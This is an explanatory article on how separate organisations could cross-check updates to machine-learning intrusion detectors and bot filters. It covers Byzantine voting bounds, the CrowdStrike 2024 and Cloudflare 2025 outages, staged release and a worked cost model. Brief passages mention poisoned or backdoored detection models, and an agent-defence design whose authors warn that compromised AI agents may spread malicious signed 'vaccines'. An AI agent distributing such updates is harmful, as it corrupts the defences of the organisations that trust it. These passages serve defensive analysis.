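# How separate networks can check each other's updates to AI cyber-defence systems

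## What it means for networks to agree on an update

An AI defence system uses machine learning to detect or block attacks on computer networks. The best-known kind is the intrusion detector, which monitors traffic for signs of a break-in. Bot filters and malware scanners are other examples. Operators update these systems often because attackers' methods and ordinary traffic both change. Some updates are faulty or sabotaged, and these can make the system miss attacks or block legitimate users.

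Many organisations run the same defence system separately, so they could check an update together before any of them relies on it. A network here is an independently run deployment of a defence system, with its own traffic, data and operators. The current model is the version in force. A candidate update is a proposed change to the model, its features (the traits of traffic that the model takes as input) or its detection content (such as rules). A validator is a network that tests a candidate update and reports a verdict.

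### Why updates are frequent and how they do harm

Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and filters web traffic, refreshes the feature file of its bot-detection model every few minutes. Intrusion detectors also become outdated quickly. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded traffic in time order and scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless traffic left alone. Guessing scores 50%. A detector trained on Wednesday's traffic and not updated scored 51.8% on Friday's, which contained a type of attack it had never seen. Retraining whenever the traffic shifted raised the score by 35 percentage points.

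An update can do harm in two ways. It can make a detector miss more attacks, which lowers recall, the share of real attacks that the detector catches. It can also make the detector block more legitimate activity, which raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events flagged as attacks. Even tiny false-positive rates matter because harmless events are so numerous. At a rate of 0.1%, a network with ten million harmless events a day gets ten thousand false alarms a day. If the system blocks whatever it flags, each false alarm interrupts legitimate activity, such as a login or payment.

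It is less clear how often updates do harm. In one controlled set-up, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that 39% of updates were harmful under a policy of installing every one. But that set-up put the new models at a disadvantage, because they had to reuse the old model's preprocessing and learned from relatively few examples. In thirteen replays of real traffic, installing every update never did worse than installing none. Alarms about changed traffic were a poor guide to whether an update would help, since the size of the alarm had almost no correlation with the later gain. The current model's recent accuracy was a better guide. Updates tended to gain more when it was lower (a correlation of about −0.57).

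Attackers can also create bad updates on purpose through poisoning, which means corrupting training data or model changes so that the resulting model misbehaves. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, a fault that appears only on inputs chosen by the attacker, so the model performs well on all other inputs, including tests. Poisoning is a particular worry in federated learning, where participants train a model together by sharing model changes but not their data, because no participant can inspect the data behind another's change. Some research schemes therefore have participants vote on each new joint model.

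Software now also writes some candidate updates. In *GRIDAI* (2025), agents built on language models write and repair rules for Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, then check that the rules have the right format and raise the correct alarms on recorded attack samples. A rule can pass these checks and still flag harmless traffic on another network.

### Four things to compare

A hospital, a university, a bank and an electricity company might all run the same intrusion detector from the same supplier, each on its own traffic. When a candidate update arrives, they could compare the bytes they received, how the supplier trained the model, how the model behaves on test data, or what effects it has once in use.

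The bytes are the easiest part to check. Each organisation computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and sends it to the others. If the bank's hash differs from the rest, the four may be facing a split view, in which a supplier or participant shows different versions of the same update to different networks.

If all four hashes match, the organisations know that they hold the same file, but not where it came from. They would all have the same poisoned model if someone had poisoned the supplier's training data. So they might ask next which data and code the supplier used, and whether training with them produced this file.

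Even if the supplier also satisfies the four organisations that the training run was honest, that run can still produce a poor model. Nobody had tampered with the handicapped models described above, but they had inherited feature scaling that suited the old traffic. Once the researchers let each new model fit its own preprocessing, the average harm under changed traffic disappeared. To learn whether the candidate works, the organisations have to run it and compare its recall and false-positive rate with those of the current model.

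Whether an update counts as an improvement can depend on whose data the networks use. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues raised the number of training examples per class from 512 to 2,000, balanced accuracy improved on all three of their public traffic datasets, by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points. The smallest gain fell below the half-point threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful improvement. Four organisations testing one candidate update on four sets of traffic should expect their results to vary at least as much.

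They could avoid the spread by sharing one test set, and all four might then get identical scores, but the effects in use can still differ. A test set leaves out the software around the model. When a faulty feature file reached Cloudflare's machines in November 2025, the newer version of its traffic-handling software returned errors, while the older version kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. A test set also leaves out volume. At the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bank's ten million harmless events a day produce ten thousand false alarms, while a hospital's two hundred thousand produce two hundred, which its analysts could plausibly read. A test that lacks the attacker's trigger will not reveal a backdoor.

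Two update files can have different hashes and still behave identically, for example when they differ only in a timestamp. A hash mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that an update is harmful.

### When the verdicts differ

Say that the hospital, the university and the electricity company approve the candidate and the bank rejects it. There are four possible explanations:

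- The update is bad, and so far only the bank's traffic has exposed the fault.
- The bank received a different version. Comparing hashes settles this in seconds.
- The update suits the other three networks and does not suit the bank, because the bank's traffic is honestly different.
- The bank's validator is faulty, or somebody who controls it is lying.

Honest difference is easy to underrate, partly because it can arise even when everyone reads the same numbers. On the traffic collection where the larger training set helped most, it cut the false-positive rate from 31.20% to 27.51% and also cut recall, from 97.86% to 97.51%. Balanced accuracy counts that as a gain of 1.67 points. A university swamped with alarms would probably take the trade, and a bank for which one missed attack is very expensive might refuse it. (Neither would really deploy a detector with error rates like these, as the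 researchers themselves point out.)

The organisations can block the update everywhere, which makes sense for a fault that would harm any network but leaves all of them on an ageing model. They can hold the update while they investigate, which keeps them on that model for less time, though the Wednesday-to-Friday collapse suggests that even a few days can be a long time. They can also let each network decide for itself, which suits networks whose traffic really does differ but is a bad response to a backdoor.

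If the update is already running, they can roll back to the previous model, provided they kept it, but this does not undo attacks that got through in the meantime. Cloudflare now falls back on the last known good configuration where it can. Where it cannot, it has decided product by product whether to keep serving traffic with reduced functionality or to stop. A staged release makes recovery easier because the operator sends the update to a small part of the deployment first and widens the release only if that part stays healthy, which leaves less to roll back. In the failures at CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025, faulty content reached machines everywhere before anyone caught the problem.

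To decide automatically, the group needs a quorum, the number of matching verdicts that triggers a decision. Because some validators will be offline, it matters a lot whether the quorum counts approvals or rejections. If the four organisations install an update only after three approvals, two offline validators are enough to block a good update. If they install it unless two validators reject it, and two are offline, both remaining validators must notice a fault to stop a bad update.

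### How many networks it takes

A Byzantine participant is one that may behave arbitrarily, including lying and telling different peers different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. Here, f is the largest number of Byzantine participants that a group wants to withstand. How large the group must be depends on f and on what its members can assume about messages. We start by assuming a fixed list of members, messages that arrive unaltered, receivers who know who sent each message, and a known limit on delay, so that everyone can tell when a message is missing.

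Agreement is easiest when everybody trusts the vote counter, perhaps an industry association. If f members vote dishonestly, at least f + 1 honest members are needed to outvote them. The group therefore needs at least f + (f + 1) = 2f + 1 voters, which means three voters to withstand one dishonest member.

Majority voting works only if the honest voters agree with each other. If the two honest voters out of three split because their traffic differs, the liar decides the result. Lamport and colleagues accept this because they hold that when honest participants divide almost equally, neither decision can count as bad. That is harder to accept here, because one of the honest validators may have found a real fault that the other's traffic does not reveal. Letting f rejections block an update would catch more such faults, but the f liars could then block any update by themselves. A majority of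 2f + 1 networks is f + 1, the smallest number of rejections that guarantees at least one came from an honest network. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, use the same reasoning for replicated servers, where a client accepts a result once f + 1 servers have returned it.

Without a trusted counter, the networks have to send each other their verdicts and do the counting themselves, and three networks are no longer enough if one of them sends false reports. Suppose the hospital sends its verdict to the university and the bank. Honest receivers must record the same verdict for the hospital, and if the hospital is honest, that must be the verdict it sent. As a check, the university and the bank send each other what they received.

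Suppose first that the bank is the liar. The hospital sends "approve" to both the bank and the university, but the bank tells the university that the hospital said "reject". The university must record "approve", because the hospital is honest.

Now suppose the hospital is the liar. It sends "approve" to the university and "reject" to the bank, and the bank truthfully passes on "reject". The university has received the same two messages as before, so it cannot tell the two cases apart and must again record "approve". The bank has received "reject" from the hospital and "approve" from the university, and by the same reasoning it must record "reject". The two honest networks now hold different records of the hospital's vote, so they may reach different decisions about the update when they count the votes.

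Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, but the conclusion is correct and a rigorous proof exists. The result extends to larger groups. If a protocol let 3f networks withstand f liars, three networks could each simulate f of them and so withstand one liar, which is impossible. Withstanding f liars therefore requires at least 3f + 1 networks.

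The problem can be solved by adding the electricity company as a fourth member. The hospital sends its verdict to the other three, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds. If the electricity company lies, the university and the bank each still have two true copies and one false one. If the hospital sends different verdicts to different members, the other three are honest, so after the exchange they hold the same three values and reach the same result. If there is no majority, they need a default, and for updates the obvious default is to keep the current model. The members repeat the procedure for all four verdicts, after which every honest network has the same list and can apply the same quorum rule to it.

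That takes nine messages per verdict, or 36 in all. With seven networks, two of them sending false reports, the same method needs an extra round of relaying and 156 messages per verdict.

### What signatures and deadlines change

A network may know who sent it a message without being able to prove it to the others. Digital signatures provide that proof. If the hospital signs its verdict, a lying bank can no longer invent a "reject" from the hospital. If the hospital signs "approve" for one member and "reject" for another, the university and the bank can compare the two verdicts and see that the hospital lied, because nobody else could have produced those signatures. They can then apply the same default. With signatures, three networks are enough to withstand one liar, and Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is possible with any number of liars.

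The same exchange can expose a split view, in which a supplier gives different networks different files for the same update. In this case the supplier takes the hospital's place, and the evidence is two different files with the same version number and valid signatures.

Signatures, though, secure only a common record of who said what. If two members out of three sign the same false approval, everyone agrees on the record, but the majority is still wrong. With or without signatures, a vote needs 2f + 1 members to give a sensible result when up to f of them may be faulty.

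All of this relies on the known limit on delay. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) examines two cases between a known limit and no limit at all. In one, a limit exists but nobody knows it. In the other, a known limit holds only from some unknown moment onwards. The table gives the smallest group that can withstand f faults with a deterministic protocol, one that makes no random choices.

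| Message delay | Members only crash | Members lie, with signatures | Members lie, without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | no minimum | no minimum | 3f + 1 |
| Limit unknown, or holds only eventually | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| No limit | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The bottom row holds even for a single crash, as Fischer and colleagues showed. *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, by Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, extended that result to a range of timing conditions. The middle row matters most for organisations communicating over the internet, and in that row signatures no longer reduce the size of the group needed.

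Castro and Liskov explain how large a group must be to reach agreement when up to f of its n members may be faulty. The group cannot wait for more than n − f answers, since f members may never reply. But the silent members may be honest and slow, so f of the answers received may be false. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f must exceed f, and n must exceed 3f. With four organisations, one of which may lie, a network can wait for three answers and at least two will be honest. With three organisations it can wait for only two answers, and one of those may be false. The same arithmetic applies to a trusted vote counter, who can manage with 2f + 1 voters only if missing votes are certain not to arrive later.

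Dwork and colleagues reject setting a deadline and treating members who miss it as faulty, because too short a deadline could soon make every honest member count as faulty. Castro and Liskov add that it is generally easier for an attacker to delay honest machines until the others exclude them than to take them over. An attacker who wants a bad update to pass might only need to flood the most careful validator with traffic on the day of the vote. In Castro and Liskov's own protocol, slow messages can postpone a decision but never cause conflicting ones, as long as no more than f members are faulty.

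All these bounds depend on f being realistic. A correlated failure, in which several validators make the same mistake for a shared reason, can push the number of faults above f. To keep faults independent, Castro and Liskov recommend that each machine run different code and a different operating system, and have its own administrator and root password. The four organisations in the example fall well short of this because they all run the same detector from the same supplier. One bug in how it loads updates could disable four validators at once.

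Majority voting assumes that all fault-free participants produce the same output, and Lamport and colleagues note that this is true only when they all use the same input. The bytes of an update, a record of its training and a shared test set meet this condition, because each has one right answer and a network that reports another has made a mistake or is lying. Each organisation's own traffic does not meet it. A Byzantine protocol can give the four organisations the same list of verdicts on that traffic, but if honest verdicts differ, the organisations still have to choose among the responses described earlier.

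### The lack of a standard

As of October 2026, separate networks seem to have no standard protocol for checking each other's updates to AI defence systems. None is apparent in recent research, though a standards body could well have a draft that researchers have not taken up. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compare candidate and current models within a single deployment.

The design proposed in *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It is a self-updating defence for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that keep memories and use tools. It protects the agents themselves rather than an organisation's traffic, but the update problem is much the same. An agent that detects an attack drafts a "vaccine", which may be a filtering rule or a small change to the model's internal workings. The system tests the vaccine on a library of harmless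 behaviour and rejects it if it blocks more than a set share, typically between 1% and 5%. This limit is loose, because at 5% an agent would lose one harmless action in twenty.

An accepted vaccine then goes out to other agents in a message that includes a hash of the attack pattern, a version number, an expiry time and a signature tied to the sender's hardware. The receiving agents verify the signature before they load the vaccine, and the system audits how well it works after deployment. The design describes no test of the vaccine's effects by the receivers before they load it, no quorum, and no rule for conflicting results. Shen and colleagues warn that agents may distribute malicious vaccines. The signature check would not stop a malicious vaccine that a compromised agent had validly signed.

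The proposal is a blueprint, and its designers have not yet run large-scale experiments on false positives or on how quickly attackers get around a vaccine. They also list standardisation among the open challenges, and the protocols, vaccine formats and audit log layouts are all still undefined.

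## Two faulty security updates: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each made a mistake in producing a routine update and sent the result straight to machines around the world. No attacker caused either failure. Both companies have published accounts detailed enough to show which outside check would have caught each fault, and how early.

### CrowdStrike's 21st field

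CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, is built around a sensor, a program that runs on each protected machine and spots attacks using machine learning and other methods. The company updates the sensor in two ways. Sensor releases carry the program code and the machine-learning models. Between releases, the company sends small files of matching rules from the cloud, so it can respond to a new attack technique without changing the code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as behavioural heuristics, separate from the AI models. The file that failed contained these rules, so the faulty update did not change any model.

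Each rule works like a completed form. Each field is a trait of activity on the machine, and the rule fills in the value to look for. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a form for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied values for only 20.

This mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests used twelve fixed cases, all with the wildcard, and the form also passed a stress test. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the first rules of this kind on 5 March and three more updates in April, and all worked as expected.

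At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified a sensor of activity between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of only 20. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine.

CrowdStrike had checked the rules before release with a program called the Content Validator. It compared them with the form's definition, which allowed 21 fields, but not with the code that supplied the values. The company's preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, gave three reasons for releasing the rules: the tests done before March, trust in the Content Validator, and the success of earlier releases. None of these involved running a rule that used the 21st field.

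CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later, but it did not fix those that had already crashed. Staff repaired these by hand at first, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July. By 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

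### What one test machine would have found

Customers could already delay sensor releases by keeping some machines one or two releases behind the latest. But this setting covered only sensor releases, so a hospital two releases behind still received the July rules at the same time as everyone else. It would have been unaffected only if its sensors were older than version 7.11, which had come out five months earlier.

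Microsoft's certification programme had the same gap. CrowdStrike submits each sensor release and the current rule files for Microsoft's tests, but rule files written later reach customers without going through the programme.

A simple test would have caught the fault. Anyone with a spare Windows machine and a recent CrowdStrike sensor could have loaded the file and waited for the next notification, and the machine would have crashed. This test needs no attack samples or labelled traffic. Honest testers would also have had little reason to disagree about the result, because the fault did not depend on what kind of organisation ran the machine. If one hospital had received the file half an hour before everyone else and reported the crash, CrowdStrike could have stopped the release.

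Comparing hashes would not have helped, because the problem was in the file that CrowdStrike meant to send.

A network whose test machine crashes may be unable to report its vote. If the group installs every update unless enough members reject it, a file that crashes all the test machines is approved. Such a group should therefore have a second machine monitor each test machine, and should count silence after installation as a rejection.

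### Cloudflare's alternating files

Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 involved the input to a machine-learning model in its bot detector. The model scores each request to a customer's website by how likely it is to come from an automated program, and customers can write rules that block requests by score. Cloudflare regenerated the model's feature file every five minutes by querying a database cluster, which is a group of machines (nodes) that together hold one database.

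At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see an underlying set of tables as well as the usual one. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. On nodes with the new permissions, it therefore also returned the underlying table's columns, which filled the file with duplicates.

The detector normally used about 60 features, and its software had reserved memory for at most 200. The bad file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare's account is a little puzzling here. It describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give about 120 features, but also puts the number above 200.)

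The permission change reached the nodes gradually. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a node that already had the change. Cloudflare sent each file to all its servers, so the service failed after a bad file and recovered after a good one. Eventually every node had the change, and the service stayed down.

Engineers found this pattern hard to explain as an internal fault, because a faulty release does not usually repair itself. They suspected a flood of hostile traffic instead. There had been a recent series of large attacks of this kind, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, went down at the same time, which turned out to be a coincidence.

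One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the problem at 11:31. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, also dates the first failures to about 11:30. But Cloudflare did not focus on restoring an earlier feature file until 13:37, and did not get a good file to its servers until 14:30. Outside monitoring showed within minutes that something was wrong, but it could not identify the feature file as the cause.

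### What a second node would have shown

If Cloudflare had run the query on two nodes each time and compared the results, it could have caught the first bad file before sending it to any server. The query retrieves a list of columns that should be the same on every node, unlike traffic at a bank and a university, which can legitimately differ. Any mismatch is therefore a reason to hold the file. Engineers would also have seen that the bad files came only from nodes with the new permissions, which would have explained why good and bad files alternated.

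Comparing files from two nodes works best early in a change. If a tenth of the nodes have the new permissions and one of them produces a bad file, a second node chosen at random will produce a different file nine times out of ten. Once nine tenths of the nodes have the change, the second file will differ only one time in ten. Once all of them have it, both nodes will produce the same bad file, which is a correlated failure. Cloudflare would then have needed to compare the new file with the one already in use. The jump from about 60 features to more than 200 would have stood out, as would the duplicate names.

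Cloudflare's customers could not have done any of this themselves, because they see only the scores and never receive the feature file. The effect on them depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes visitors' requests to customers' websites, handled their traffic. On the newer version, visitors got an error page. On the older version, websites stayed up, but because of the zero scores, customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of people. Customers on that version who did not use the scores in their rules noticed nothing.

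Networks testing this same file could therefore have reached different verdicts. Suppose a hospital runs the newer proxy, while a bank, a university and an electricity company run the older one. The hospital sees its site fail and rejects the file. The university and the electricity company have no bot rules, so they see no fault and approve it. The bank's bot rules turn away its own customers, but if its test counts only server errors, the bank approves the file too. The file passes by three votes to one, although no network should receive it.

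For this kind of fault, it would be better to hold the update as soon as one network reports a crash than to wait for a majority, as long as that network names the software version and the file that caused the crash. The others can then try to reproduce it, which takes minutes. A dishonest member could still delay updates with false reports, but each one would fail this test, and the group would soon learn to distrust that member.

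Customers also need to be able to act on what they see. During the outage, a bank could in principle have switched off its bot rules. But Cloudflare's login page relied on a tool that had also failed, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings.

### Staged release and what it misses

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both responded by releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike now collects data on each new rule at every stage before moving on, and rolls the rule back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where they receive rule files. The company began testing every new rule before release, changed the sensor so that it cannot read past the end of the list, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

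Since 2025, Microsoft has required vendors in its programme for makers of Windows security software to release updates in stages and monitor the effects. They must also test how they would respond to an incident.

Cloudflare had long released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, with automatic rollback. It did not stage configuration changes, including updates to the feature file, because it valued being able to change settings worldwide within seconds. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had closed this gap with a system called Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the health of the service and automatically reverses the change if there is trouble. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, which seems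 plausible for a fault that causes errors as soon as the file loads.

Staged release depends on the supplier watching the right signals. A crash is easy to notice, and so is a bot score of zero for every request if somebody monitors the scores. The hardest faults to notice are those that reduce recall, the share of attacks a system detects. CrowdStrike lists crashes, surges in false positives and performance problems as examples of what its stages should catch, but a detector that has stopped recognising half of all attacks may cause none of these. It could even appear to work better, because it raises fewer alarms. To find such a fault, someone has to run known attacks through the new version and compare the results with those of the current model.

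Letting customers choose when to install an update also has a weakness, because each would rather others went first. If most wait, the first group may be too small or too unusual to reveal a fault, and those who wait stay exposed to whatever the update was meant to stop. A rota would spread the burden of going first among the members of a group.

Work to make changes safer can itself cause an outage, as Cloudflare found in February 2026. Some of its customers bring their own internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to the internet. Staff used to remove blocks of these addresses by hand when customers asked. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that engineers wrote a task to automate these removals, as part of the same programme that produced Snapstone. The task was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion. Because of a bug,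 it left the relevant setting empty, so the server returned every block and the task began to delete them all.

It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. The outage lasted six hours and seven minutes. Tests had missed the bug because they covered removals requested by a customer but not those a task made by itself, and because the test data was not realistic enough.

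The damage was limited because the task worked through the list gradually. At that pace, it would have taken a little over three hours to remove everything. But nothing would have stopped it automatically, and the system for quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in use. About 300 blocks had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine to restore them. Tuber and Trumic plan an automatic cut-off that stops changes when they happen too fast or too widely.

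### The case for speed

Every check takes time, and attackers can use that time. In a June 2026 statement, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urged organisations to install security patches faster. They argued that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack, so delays are becoming more dangerous. They were particularly concerned about operational systems with long update cycles.

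The statement is about software patches, but much of its argument also applies to detection models. CrowdStrike defends its rule files on similar grounds, arguing that if a defender takes days to update its sensors to recognise a new attack technique, attackers have those days to use it. Cloudflare makes a similar case for updating its bot detector so often.

Rushing out a security update can also cause an outage. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, which affected 28% of the applications behind its service for about 25 minutes. The company was rushing at the time to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

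Vicens and Anand (2026), in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, report that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly twenty times as many as in the same month a year earlier. Experts told them that rushed patching was probably behind a series of recent outages at banks and other companies. One expert, the technology chief of a security firm, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. US officials said the outages appeared to be unrelated to each other, but rushed patching could still explain them, since many firms can make similar mistakes separately. The link to patching remains expert opinion rather than the finding of an investigation.

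The Five Eyes agencies ask for speed, but they also tell leaders to assume that breaches will occur, prepare for fast containment and recovery, and avoid relying on a single product.

### A worked example

How long it is worth waiting for a check depends on how likely the update is to be bad, how many networks a bad update would reach, and how dangerous it is to go without the update in the meantime. The following numbers are invented to show how these factors interact.

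Imagine 1,000 networks that run the same defence system. Losses are in network-hours, where one network-hour means one network out of action for an hour. Assume that:

- One update in 1,000 is bad, and a bad update puts a network out of action for 24 hours.
- The update stops an attack that is already under way. Each day, the attack breaks into one unprotected network in 1,000, and a break-in costs that network 240 hours.
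- Ten networks can try the update first, and their trial reveals nine out of ten bad updates.

If all the networks install the update at once, the expected loss is 1/1,000 × 1,000 × 24, or 24 network-hours. With a trial, a bad update usually harms only the first ten networks, which adds about 0.2 network-hours to the expected loss. One time in ten, the trial misses the fault and the update harms all 1,000 networks, which adds another 2.4. The expected loss from bad updates is then about 2.6 network-hours.

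Meanwhile, the other 990 networks remain unprotected. The attack breaks into an average of 0.99 of them per day, and each of those loses 240 hours, so each hour of delay leads to an average loss of 9.9 network-hours.

| Length of trial | Loss from bad updates | Loss from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 hour | 2.6 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| 1 day | 2.6 | 237.6 | 240.2 |

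On these assumptions, a trial is worthwhile if it takes less than about two hours and ten minutes. A ten-minute trial is well worth running, but a full day of testing is ten times worse than no testing. The table favours short trials because it assumes that they catch as many faults as long ones, which is reasonable for a crash like CrowdStrike's but not for a slow loss of recall.

A trial can run much longer if nobody is using the attack yet. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck told Vicens and Anand that 100,000 software flaws had become public in 2026, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them. That count is a minimum, since some exploitation goes unnoticed. For an update that guards against a random one of those flaws, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 1.4% of the figure above, and the longest worthwhile trial grows to more than six days. This suggests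 two queues: a fast one for updates against attacks in progress, and a slower one for the rest. Detection updates will often belong in the fast queue, because companies tend to write them after seeing an attack.

Very frequent updates need a different estimate. Cloudflare produced a feature file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If one file in 100,000 is bad, and nothing else in the example changes, the longest worthwhile delay drops to 78 seconds. In practice, each file probably adds much less protection than a new detection rule, so a somewhat longer delay would be fine. Cloudflare thinks that if its servers had fallen back on safe default settings in November, at worst they would have lost some real-time fine-tuning. Even so, a committee could not vote on each file in time, so the checks would have to be automatic, such as counting the features or comparing two database nodes.

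The example leaves out some harms that strengthen the case for checking. It treats 1,000 networks failing together as no worse than the same failures spread over a year, but if all the hospitals in a region fail on the same morning, the region has nowhere to send its patients. An outage can also create openings for attackers when staff improvise. After the November failure, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected firms, including what emergency routing changes they had made and who had approved them.

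It also treats bad updates as accidents that occur at a steady rate. But an attacker who poisons an update can choose when to do it, and would probably choose a time when everybody is in a hurry.

### Temporary shields

A temporary defence could give administrators more time to test a patch. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool designed to provide such a defence on Linux systems. It uses a "shield", a small program that blocks the specific behaviour an attack relies on while legitimate requests continue. Geller (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation*, says it is meant to protect systems during testing, which sometimes takes days.

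OpenAI says that AI agents can help write and test a shield. The operator can first observe how the shield would affect running applications, then decide whether to enforce it. The machine verifies the shield's digital signature before loading it, and a security chip supports a record of which shields the machine has loaded or removed. The machine can load or remove a shield without restarting.

If a shield stopped nine in ten attacks during the wait, the longest worthwhile trial in the example above would grow from about two hours to nearly 22. That would leave time for several organisations to test an update on their own traffic and compare results.

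The evidence so far is far too limited to show that shields can do this. It consists of one controlled test, in which a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent blocked an attack on a running search service. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* points out that the project's own builders designed and ran the test. The tool is a pre-release version that needs a specially modified Linux kernel. One of its engineers has said his team often finds flaws for which the kernel has no suitable place to attach a shield.

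According to Cruzado, in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security*, Shirudo also prevents two security monitoring tools, Tetragon and Falco, from loading their kernel programs while it is enforcing its controls. An operator who uses Shirudo to protect against one flaw could therefore lose the monitoring that would reveal other attacks.

Shirudo would not have prevented either of these failures. CrowdStrike's update went to Windows machines and was meant to detect a family of attack techniques, not to protect unpatched software. Cloudflare's feature file described the behaviour of bots, so there was no software flaw to shield. The tool is more relevant to cases like the React flaw of December 2025, but Cloudflare was already deploying its own quick protection against that flaw, which caused that month's outage.

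A shield is an urgent update to a security system, so somebody has to check it too. It should be easier to check than most updates, because it affects one operation and an operator can remove it immediately. OpenAI hopes eventually to publish tested shields at the same time as the flaws they cover. If that happens, thousands of networks could load the same new shield within hours. The first few to try it could then warn the rest, provided they have an agreed way to report what they find.

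## Testing an intrusion detector on another network's traffic

The first network to try a security update can easily report a crash on a test machine, but to report a loss of recall, a validator needs traffic in which it already knows which events are attacks.

### From labelled traffic to a verdict

The validator begins with a sample of its own traffic, usually recorded as flows. A flow summarises one exchange between two machines, including how long it lasted and how many packets and bytes went each way. Analysts label each flow as harmless or as an attack. The validator then runs the current model and the candidate update on the same flows, calculates the recall and false-positive rate of each, and applies a rule to the difference, such as approving the candidate if recall does not fall and the false-positive rate does not rise.

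Two honest validators can follow this procedure exactly and still disagree. Their networks may face different attacks or carry different harmless traffic. For example, a candidate that treats large night-time uploads as data theft could work well at a bank but badly at a university whose researchers copy data overnight. Analysts at the two networks may also label the same kind of event differently. If the samples are small, the results may differ just by chance.

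Labelling takes the most effort. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) cite an estimate that a company can label only 80 malware samples a day, and labelling network traffic also takes expert knowledge. At 80 a day, labelling 1,000 attacks would take two and a half working weeks, and many networks don't have that many attacks of their own to label.

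### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that a network combine its own harmless traffic with labelled attacks from elsewhere. They argue that harmless traffic differs from network to network, while an attack looks much the same whatever its target. For example, a machine in a botnet (a group of hijacked computers) regularly contacts its controller whichever network it is on.

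The XeNIDS framework converts public datasets to a common format, separates the attacks from the harmless traffic, and recombines them. The experiments used six datasets, twelve shared features and a separate random forest for each type of attack. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees. The results were scored by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks.

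Detectors trained on CTU13, a dataset of botnet traffic, scored 98.1% on that dataset's own botnets. On botnets from all the datasets the score fell to 80.0%, and on attacks that flood a service with requests it was 38.1%. When the researchers added detectors trained on the borrowed attacks, the scores rose to 98.8% and 99.9%. Some detectors coped with attacks they had never seen. Those trained on ToN-IoT, a dataset from internet-connected devices, scored 82.1% on botnets although their training data contained none. (The scores on unfamiliar attacks are a little generous, because the researchers first tried every detector on a few samples of each attack and then used the best one.)

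These tests do not measure false alarms on other networks, because the harmless traffic always came from the detector's home network. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) makes this objection and argues for testing on a completely new dataset, including its harmless traffic.

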